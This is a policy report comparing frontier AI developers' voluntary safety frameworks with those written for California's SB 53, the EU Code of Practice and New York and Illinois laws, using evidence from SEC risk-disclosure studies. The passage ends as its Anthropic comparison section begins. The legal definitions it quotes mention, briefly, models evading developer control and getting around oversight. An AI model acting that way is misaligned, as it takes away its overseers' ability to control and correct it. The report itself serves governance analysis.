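# Do AI Safety Frameworks Written for Regulators Differ from Voluntary Ones?

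## What safety frameworks are and what the law now asks of them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer of advanced AI models will assess and limit the most severe risks from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or loss of control over a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed over the next year and a half, though no law required any of these companies to publish one.

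Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those who sign its safety and security chapter also commit to writing a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary policies and each wrote a separate compliance framework for the law, while Google, xAI and Meta rewrote their existing documents. We can therefore compare frameworks written for regulators with voluntary ones, and ask whether those written for regulators are more exact about risk or only more careful about liability.

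### What a framework contains

A hypothetical developer worried about biological weapons would build its framework around a capability threshold, a specified level of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The threshold might be a model that lets someone with an undergraduate biology degree plan the production of a known pathogen, when the same person would fail with only a search engine.

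The company then needs an evaluation, a test of whether a given model has reached that point. It could recruit volunteers with the right degree, give half of them the model and the other half ordinary internet access, and have specialists mark the plans that both groups produce. If the volunteers with the model do markedly better, the company must apply the safeguards in its framework. It trains the model to refuse such requests, filters conversations, and gives only biologists whose identity it has checked access to the full capability. It also needs security, because a thief who copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) could remove every refusal. Finally, it needs governance, which covers who decides that the test results are good enough, who can overrule that person, and when the company revises the framework. Somebody must then judge whether to release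 the model despite the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after all these measures.

At nearly every step, the company can be exact or vague. In the example above, the result depends heavily on what "markedly better" means. A stricter developer would write down, before the trial, how large a difference between the two groups counts as markedly better.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for a safety framework (METR, 2025). It is written as if by a hypothetical developer, with example language in some places and blanks in others. METR drew mainly on the EU Code, and secondarily on common elements of existing voluntary policies. The text is in the public domain and any company can copy it, so similar wording in two companies' frameworks may come from the template.

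### How the voluntary policies began

Anthropic called its 2023 document the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised not to train or release models beyond a level until the matching safeguards were in place.

Governments encouraged others to do something similar. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, ministers urged the leading laboratories to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed processes that such policies might include. OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

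Later that month, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In the month of the Paris summit, Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft.

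These were promises to the public, and a company that broke one faced little more than embarrassment. It could also rewrite its policy at any time. California's lawmakers gave uneven reporting as a reason to legislate. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them were providing reporting "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

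### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

"Large frontier developers" must have a safety framework. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning. A company with a model of that size but lower revenue doesn't need a framework, but it must publish some basic facts about each new model and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

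"Catastrophic risk" has an exact and rather narrow meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
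- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded from the definition information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition does not cover a model that assists ten thousand separate petty frauds, however large the total loss. On a plain reading, it also does not cover a hacker who uses a model to attack a power grid and supervises it throughout.

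A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those tests;
4. reviewing both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
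5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding what triggers an update;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. recognizing critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. running internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. managing the risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

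The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each item, but sets no minimum number of thresholds (they "may" have several tiers), no standard that a safeguard must reach and no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. A developer that wrote "we decide case by case whether to involve third parties" would arguably have dealt with the fifth item. The document is still more than a form to fill in, because the developer has a duty to comply with whatever it writes.

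Developers must review the framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute doesn't define "material" or an adequate justification. Still, a developer can no longer silently drop a material promise from its framework.

The law also bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. On its face, the ban on false statements about risk would cover blog posts,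 press interviews and voluntary policies as well as the compliance framework. It would therefore still apply to a company's voluntary policy if the company kept that policy separate from its compliance framework.

The penalty for breaking one's own framework applies only to the document that serves as the company's framework under the statute, which gives companies a reason to keep bolder promises elsewhere. A large developer is liable if it fails to follow that framework, fails to publish a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement or fails to report a critical safety incident. The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

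Some of the information the law requires is not public. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports under the act.

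### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission released its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) noted that Meta declined to sign, citing possible harm to innovation in Europe.

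The EU defines the risks it covers more broadly than California does, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Under the AI Act, a "systemic risk" is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Signatories to the Code must always assess four such risks, and search for others: CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, is not on California's list. Unlike California's list, the Code also covers cyberattacks by human hackers who use a model for help.

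In the Code's first commitment, signatories agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable. Much of the required content concerns thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. For each tier, the signatory must outline the safeguards it would need when a model reaches that tier. It must also estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached, and give its reasons and uncertainties. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution.

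The signatory must state its tiers and explain how using them keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities or safeguards that users learn to get around. It may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The framework must also state who in the company is responsible for risk and whether outsiders, including governments, have any say in the decision to proceed.

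The Code doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable; each company proposes its own criteria and argues for them. Risk estimates don't need numbers, since a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough. The Code does define "state of the art", as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That standard is demanding and changes as the field advances, so a framework that met it in 2025 could fall short in 2027 if it isn't updated.

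Each update comes with a changelog that gives a version number and date and explains how and why the framework changed. At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework no longer works, the signatory assesses whether its processes are still adequate and whether it has followed them. The assessment has to list any cases where the signatory did not follow them, with the reasons.

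The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees more than the public does. It gets access to a company's unredacted framework within five business days of its final internal approval, and to every update on the same terms. It also receives a Model Report for each model, normally by the day of release, with the detailed case for why the risks are acceptable and all the relevant test results. Signatories have to publish only a summarized version, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A thin public text from a signatory may be a summary of a fuller one that the AI Office holds, so its vagueness is weak evidence that the analysis behind it is vague.

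Developers of new models have had to meet the AI Act's rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

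### Describing an approach and filling in a specification

Both regimes cover thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and updates, but they differ in how much a company may decide for itself. California mainly requires a developer to describe whatever approach it chooses and then follow it. The Code requires signatories to include specific elements (measurable tiers, a justification, a forecast and a changelog), and a framework that lacks them is deficient even if the company follows it fully.

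The difference is easiest to see in the November 2025 version of the sample framework, where METR (2025) marked which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Even the Code needs some interpretation. It calls for a "high-level description" of a company's processes. METR took this to include how the signatory will meet the five commitments that run from identifying risks to securing the model, but a company's lawyers might read the requirement more narrowly.

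In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency, California's lighter approach, is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable case for the statute, but the statute also allows a framework written only for California to be general. If a company uses one document for both California and the EU, and it contains detailed tiers and forecasts, the EU's rules are the more likely reason.

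### New York and Illinois

Two more states have followed California. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text in 2026 with one much closer to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics as SB 53. Some summaries still give the older New York figures of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. It is unclear whether a court would give this difference any weight, but it gives New York's Attorney General an argument against a vague framework that California's Attorney General does not have.

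The penalties are also higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act and may consider further disclosure requirements. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. Registration is already open, and on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

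Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer must each year hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains every deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Because the act obliges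 a developer to comply with its own framework, the auditor will have to work out what the framework commits the developer to, and vague commitments will be hard to audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a "de facto national compliance standard", since the big developers operate in all three states. These developers can presumably write one framework for all three laws if it meets the strictest wording on content, which is New York's "in detail".

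### The documents

The table lists the main documents. The late-2025 versions and their dates come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Developer | Voluntary policy | First published | Version in late 2025 | Response to the new laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.2, 14 May 2025 (revised again in February 2026) | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 |
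| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Rewrote its existing document |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Rewrote its existing document |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | 20 August 2025 | Rewrote its existing document |

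Only the earliest versions are clearly free of the law's influence, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. All five late-2025 versions predate Newsom's signature on SB 53, so they were voluntary under California law. But Google's and xAI's came out after the final Code, which both companies had signed. Drafts of the Code had been circulating since November 2024, so even Anthropic and OpenAI could have read them before revising their policies in the spring of 2025.

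This report compares frameworks mainly on four points. Specificity is how far a sentence commits the company to something an outsider could check, such as a named test, a number, a deadline or a responsible officer. Thresholds are the capability levels at which the company says it will act, and what it says it will do at each. Hedging is wording that weakens a commitment or leaves it open, such as "may", "as appropriate" or an undefined "acceptable". Some of it may come straight from the regulator, since the Code uses "appropriate" throughout, though its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Revision history is the public record of what a company changed, when it did so, and the reason it gave.

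## Why a legal duty might sharpen or blunt a risk document

A legal duty changes what a company stands to gain or lose from each sentence of its safety framework. Some of those changes favor exact writing and others favor vagueness, and reasoning alone can't settle which effect is stronger. Experience with AI is short, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but American stock-market law offers a longer record. From 1995 Congress gave listed companies a legal reward for describing their risks well, and in December 2005 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered most of them to describe those risks every year. Researchers have compared what companies wrote under the two arrangements.

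### How the law could make a framework more exact

Suppose a developer has never published anything about the risks of using its own unreleased models in-house. While frameworks were voluntary, the omission did it little harm, because readers seldom notice a missing topic that nobody has raised. SB 53 lists this topic among those a framework must address, so anyone can now spot the omission, and the Attorney General can sue over it. The developer has to write something, so someone must ask its engineers what they do. If they have no procedure, the company can create one or publish a paragraph that shows it has none. Readers benefit either way, and the benefit should be largest for companies that had disclosed little before.

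Liability should also make the text more truthful. In a voluntary policy, a company can present an ambition as a practice. If a developer writes that it tests every model before staff use it, when it tests only most of them, SB 53 exposes it to a fine for a false statement about compliance. A careful company will therefore ask the testing team to confirm the sentence before publication, and then either start testing every model or correct the sentence. This can work without a lawsuit, as long as the company thinks one is possible.

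Readers may also trust a statement more when the law requires the company to keep making it. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) reviews work by Cheng, Liao and Zhang on small listed companies that the SEC released from certain disclosure duties in 2008. Shares in companies that kept disclosing voluntarily still became harder to trade, though less so than shares in companies that stopped. Investors seem to have valued a voluntary promise to disclose less than the same promise backed by a legal duty.

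The duty to justify changes affects later versions of the document, because a weak reason for dropping a promise invites attention. Public companies must update their risk sections each quarter if the risks have materially changed, and these compulsory updates do seem to contain news. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies presenting such updates had significantly lower stock returns, relative to the market, around the filing date, apparently because the news was bad.

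### How it could make one vaguer

SB 53 lets each developer choose most of its own standards and then holds the developer to them. A company that faces punishment for breaking its promises can protect itself by promising less, without changing how it tests or secures its models. A weaker document therefore need not mean weaker practice, but readers would be unable to tell from it whether practice had weakened.

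A legal duty also changes who writes the document. A researcher drafting a voluntary policy wants colleagues in the field to take it seriously, and so tends to include numbers. Once a court might read the text, the company's lawyers review it and check each sentence for commitments the company could fail to meet. Numbers and deadlines make such failures easy to show, and lawyers have little reason to keep them, since they are blamed for losing a case but not for telling readers too little. The duty to justify changes adds to this caution. It makes promises awkward to withdraw, so a company will hesitate to try a bold one before it knows what keeping it will require.

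A legal minimum can become the target. Before there was a law, a developer would naturally compare its framework with that of its most ambitious rival. Now it can tell customers that it complies even if its framework only meets the minimum, and an employee who wants a stronger promise has to explain why the company should do more than the law requires. But firms may also aim for a minimum when disclosure is voluntary. In a mathematical model, Suijs and Wielhouwer's *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* shows that firms facing possible regulation raise their voluntary disclosure mostly just far enough to deter it. If AI developers wrote their early policies partly to fend off legislation, that motive weakened when the legislation passed, and some later loss of ambition could come from the end of the threat rather than from lawyers' advice.

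Companies may also move out of a duty's reach. When the SEC extended its reporting rules in 1999 to a lightly regulated share market, many companies moved to a still less regulated one, according to research by Bushee and Leuz that Nelson and Pritchard cite. An AI developer can't easily leave California, but it could put its boldest promises out of the duty's reach by moving them to a separate voluntary policy.

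Both arguments could be right, because they apply most strongly to different companies. The same law could improve the frameworks of companies that had written little and weaken those of companies that had promised the most.

### A worked example with a $1 million fine

In a hypothetical example, a developer that releases one new model a year is choosing between a precise and a vague sentence for its compliance framework. It could promise to run a trial of biological weapons risk with at least 100 volunteers before each release and publish the result within 30 days, or it could promise only "appropriate evaluations" of biological risk.

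Assume that in any year there is a 20% chance that the schedule slips and the developer falls short of what an ordinary reader would expect from either sentence. With the precise promise, the Attorney General has a 50% chance of learning about the failure and proving it, since it is a matter of counting volunteers and checking a date. With the vague promise the chance is 2%, because the state would have to show that whatever the developer did was not "appropriate". The expected fine is the chance of a breach, times the chance of proof, times the fine:

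- precise promise: 0.20 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $100,000
- vague promise: 0.20 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $4,000

Vagueness saves the developer $96,000 a year, even if a court always imposes the maximum. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is only about 0.02% of revenue, and it would hardly cover the lawyers' time. But the fine also gives the developer little reason to keep its promise. A developer that skips the trial under the precise wording expects to pay 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. If the trial and the delay would cost it $2 million, and it cares only about the fine, it will skip the trial. California's penalty alone is too small to sharpen or blunt the document much.

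Reputational damage and larger penalties increase what a company loses if someone proves a breach. The table keeps the same probabilities and changes only this loss. The EU row assumes that the AI Office would treat the broken promise as a breach of the AI Act itself, which is far from certain.

| Loss from a proven breach | Expected loss, precise promise | Expected loss, vague promise | Saving from vagueness |
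|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum fine) | $100,000 | $4,000 | $96,000 |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a repeat violation) | $300,000 | $12,000 | $288,000 |
| $51 million (California's fine plus $50 million in lost business) | $5.1 million | $204,000 | $4.9 million |
| $300 million (EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue) | $30 million | $1.2 million | $28.8 million |

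With $50 million of business at risk, a company has a financial incentive to be vague, and nearly all of that incentive comes from reputation. But precision can also help a company's reputation. A hospital group or a defense ministry might prefer a supplier whose promises it can check, and researchers might prefer to work for one. If such advantages bring in more than $4.9 million a year, the precise sentence is the better choice. Newspapers also don't have to meet the Attorney General's standard of proof, so a leaked memo about a skipped trial could damage even a company that had promised only "appropriate" tests. This reduces the financial advantage of the vague sentence.

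A larger fine multiplies both expected losses and leaves the vague promise cheaper. The ranking can change if vagueness is itself a violation. Write *b* for the chance of a breach, *p* and *q* for the chances of proving it under the precise and the vague wording, *v* for the chance that an authority penalizes the vague wording as such, and *L* for the loss, which is assumed to be the same for both offenses. The precise promise costs *bpL* on average and the vague one costs (*v* + *bq*)*L*. The precise promise is cheaper when

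*v* > *b*(*p* − *q*)

The size of the loss cancels out. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.48, or 9.6%, so a developer that expects at least a 10% chance of a penalty for vagueness should write the precise sentence, whether the penalty is $1 million or $300 million. That is a reason to expect more from the EU's requirement for measurable tiers, and perhaps from New York's "in detail" requirement, than from California's larger-sounding threat to fine companies for broken promises.

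The threshold also depends on how reliably a company keeps its commitments, because a reliable company risks less by stating them precisely. If a developer tracks its commitments well enough to cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%, a 2.4% risk of a penalty for vagueness is enough to make it prefer precision.

### The American precedent

Shareholders in the United States can bring class actions when a company's forecast proves wrong and its share price falls. Congress worried that these suits were discouraging managers from making forecasts. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, it created a safe harbor that shields a company from liability for forward-looking statements if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. Describing risks in annual reports remained optional for most companies, but those that expected lawsuits now had a good reason to do it properly.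 The congressional report on the act stated that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. Courts denied protection when warnings were cursory, stayed the same while the risks changed, or were too hard for an average investor to understand.

The SEC's 2005 rule required most listed companies, with exceptions for small ones, to include a risk section in their annual reports. The agency asked for plain English and warned against boilerplate, but it did not specify which risks to cover. Before the rule, the section was voluntary, but companies had a legal incentive to write a good one because the 1995 act gave them protection for describing their risks well. SB 53 looks more like the 2005 rule, because it requires developers to describe their risks and gives them no extra protection for doing it well.

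Nelson and Pritchard, an accounting scholar and a law professor, expected the 2005 rule to change the text mainly at companies with little to fear from lawsuits. They estimated each listed company's chance of a securities class action in each year from features such as its size, share turnover and recent stock returns. The risk was concentrated in the top tenth of companies, where it averaged 13.1% a year, compared with 3.8% in the next tenth. They then randomly sampled about 5% of each of two groups. The first sample had 181 companies that had been in the riskiest tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and the second had 112 that had never been in the riskiest 40%. They followed the annual reports of both samples through 2010.

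They measured three properties of each risk section. Length was the number of words. Repetition was the share of three-word sequences that a section had in common with the previous year's, out of all the sequences in either version:

repetition = |*S*(A) ∩ *S*(B)| / |*S*(A) ∪ *S*(B)|

Here *S*(A) and *S*(B) are the sets of sequences in the two texts, and identical texts score 1. They measured readability with the Fog index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. The result is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. The medians below come from their descriptive statistics, with the lengths converted from logarithms and rounded.

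| Median risk section | Low lawsuit risk, 1996–2004 | Low lawsuit risk, 2005–2010 | High lawsuit risk, 1996–2004 | High lawsuit risk, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 240 | 2,600 | 2,250 | 5,400 |
| Repetition from the year before | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Fog index | 23.0 | 20.9 | 21.4 | 21.7 |

While risk sections were optional, the companies that feared lawsuits wrote more, revised more and wrote more readably. Legal exposure had improved their text. In this case, vague text forfeited the legal protection, so lawyers had reason to insist on detail.

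After the 2005 rule, the low-risk companies' sections grew about tenfold and required about two fewer years of schooling to read. Their length had barely changed before then, so the rule is the obvious cause of the growth. The high-risk companies' sections had been growing steadily since 1996, so their later growth may owe little to the rule. With company size and other features held constant, high-risk companies wrote about 3.7 times as much as low-risk ones before 2005 and about twice as much afterwards.

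Nelson and Pritchard's weakest finding is that the low-risk companies revised their text more under the mandate. Repetition at these companies fell sharply in 2005, when they had to write largely new sections, but soon returned to its old level. The gap between the two groups' average repetition scores narrowed from 0.15 to 0.01, but half of that change came from high-risk companies repeating themselves more. A first framework written for the law may likewise look fresh simply because it is new, so the second and third versions will be a better test.

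The companies mostly reused their own wording. Risk sections from two different companies shared only about 2% of their three-word sequences on average. Safety frameworks may share more wording across developers, who can all draw on METR's template and the Code's text.

A risk section can be long, novel and readable without being informative, so Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether longer sections preceded more volatile share prices over the following year. In the voluntary period, they did at high-risk companies, but at low-risk companies longer sections preceded lower volatility. Under the mandate, longer sections preceded higher volatility in both groups, with no significant difference between them. By this measure, the rule made risk sections informative at low-risk companies, which had previously had little reason to make them so, while those at high-risk companies stayed informative.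 However, the mandatory years include the 2008 financial crisis, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies exempt from the rule, so some of the change could have other causes.

They also found that high-risk companies added text when their risk of a lawsuit rose, but that companies did not cut text when the risk fell. This helps explain why such documents grow. Keeping an old warning has almost no downside, while deleting it could look foolish later.

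Companies also found a defensive use for the compulsory section. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that it can also serve as the cautionary language that the safe harbor requires. HKUST (2022), where two of the three work, reported that companies that had avoided describing their risks until 2005 issued more forward-looking statements afterwards, because their managers felt safer from lawsuits. The defensive text thus benefited investors, who got more forecasts. SB 53 doesn't reward warnings in this way, because its good-faith exemption doesn't depend on how many a company publishes.

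### What readers got from the compulsory sections

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, studied 9,076 annual reports from the first four years of the mandate, fiscal 2005 to 2008. They initially suspected that managers would write vaguely, because frank text could help competitors or damage a manager's career. Their examples include the gun maker Remington Arms, which had warned investors about economic downturns, the weather and acts of God.

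Managers also had legal reasons to be specific. Investors who sued Credit Suisse over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities relied heavily on a letter in which the SEC had criticized the bank's 2007 annual report, including its vague risk section. The bank settled for $70 million in 2011.

To find out which pressure was stronger, Campbell and colleagues counted more than 300 risk-related terms and sorted them into five types of risk, such as financial, tax and legal. The mix of terms was closely related to each company's circumstances, which would not be expected if the sections were pure boilerplate. Companies with more debt devoted a larger share of their risk terms to financial risk, companies with low tax rates to tax risk, and larger companies to litigation. The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, the share for financial risk was about six percentage points higher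 at a company with debt at 50% of its assets than at one with debt at 10%. The average share for financial risk was 13%.

Investors seemed to use the text, but the effect was small. A company at the 75th percentile for the amount of risk disclosure had about 1.9% higher share volatility over the next year than one at the 25th percentile, after adjustment for its earlier volatility and other features. Because all of the reports date from after the rule, the study can't show that the rule improved anything, but it does show that compulsory text can reflect a company's actual risks. It measures how much a company wrote about each risk, not how precisely.

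Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity more directly. They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations in each risk section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the number of words, excluding common filler words. A warning that names Microsoft as the rival and gives the share of profit at stake scores higher than a warning about "competition from other firms". Accounting students also rated a sample of sections by hand, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, a reasonable but far from perfect match.

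In their sample of 14,865 annual reports, the average risk section grew 44% as the duty became routine, from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while specific terms fell from 5.57% of the text to 5.22%. Companies added specific information, but they added general text faster. The decline in the share is small, and because the figures start after the mandate, they can't show whether companies wrote more specifically when disclosure was voluntary.

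When a section's specificity score was one standard deviation higher, the share price moved by an extra 0.08 percentage points, up or down, in the three days around the filing. This is a modest effect, since the average move was about 4%. Numbers mattered more than names, and sums of money and dates mattered most. The researchers also checked whether the score merely picked out companies whose shares always reacted strongly to annual reports. When they applied each company's 2006 score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, the relation disappeared.

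In a smaller sample of 627 company-years, Morgan Stanley analysts had published both an optimistic and a pessimistic price forecast for the same share. A wide gap between the two should indicate that the share's future price is uncertain. The gap predicted how far the price would end up from the analysts' central forecast, but only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

Hope and colleagues also found that companies that spend heavily on research write less specific risk sections, presumably because exact statements would help competitors. Among companies with any research spending, they found no detectable market response to specificity. Frontier AI developers are among the most research-intensive companies, and a precise account of a dangerous capability could help attackers as well as rivals. Their frameworks would therefore likely be somewhat vague under any law.

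Developers may also have a commercial reason to be vague. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which more specific text about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while more specific text about its consequences made them less willing. By the same logic, a developer that wants to reassure its customers might be exact about its tests but vague about the harm they are meant to prevent.

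Practitioners have a lower opinion of these sections than Campbell and colleagues do. According to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute examined the risk sections of 50 large companies and found them typically vague, repetitive and "boilerplate". In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang suggest that the disagreement may arise because most of the academic evidence predates the financial crisis. A section full of stock phrases could also still show where a company's troubles are by how much space it gives each subject. The SEC has responded to the length of these sections by requiring companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a two-page summary, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial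 Risks?*

### Where the comparison breaks down

The stock-market studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train frontier models. With so few, one general counsel's drafting style could look like an effect of the law. No statistical test would tell the two apart, so we have to read the documents themselves.

The stock-market researchers could also use share prices to tell whether a text contained anything new, but no share price isolates the effect of a safety framework. Alphabet's and Meta's shares, for example, respond to advertising revenue, spending on data centers and much else. More importantly, a framework mostly concerns harm to people other than shareholders, unlike a risk section, which concerns harm to shareholders themselves. So investors could correctly ignore a framework that was very informative about the danger to everyone else.

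In the American record, fear of shareholder lawsuits, combined with the safe harbor, led companies at high risk of being sued to write good risk disclosures before they had to. Private plaintiffs can't sue for SB 53's penalties, so AI developers are in this respect closer to Nelson and Pritchard's low-risk companies, whose disclosures improved because a regulator required it. But that regulator, the SEC, reads companies' filings and objects to weak ones. Hope and colleagues describe an SEC reviewer who told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that one of its risk factors was "too broad and generic". The EU's AI Office, which receives unredacted frameworks, could do the same, and so could New York's new office, but California has set up no comparable review.

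Risk sections and safety frameworks also serve different purposes. A risk section mainly lists warnings, and a company loses little by warning of too much, so these sections typically list everything that could go wrong. A safety framework consists largely of promises, and the company might break any promise it adds, so a framework should typically err by covering each required topic while committing to little on any of them. The American evidence is therefore a better guide to whether a legal duty fills gaps in coverage than to whether it weakens commitments, and it probably understates the pressure on developers to be vague when they write to meet a legal requirement.

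## Anthropic's two documents compared

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, and has since rewritten it once and amended it four times. It revised the compliance framework three times between March and July 2026. Because both documents cover the same models, we can compare them and see whether a change in one led to a change in the other.

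### What the compliance framework covers

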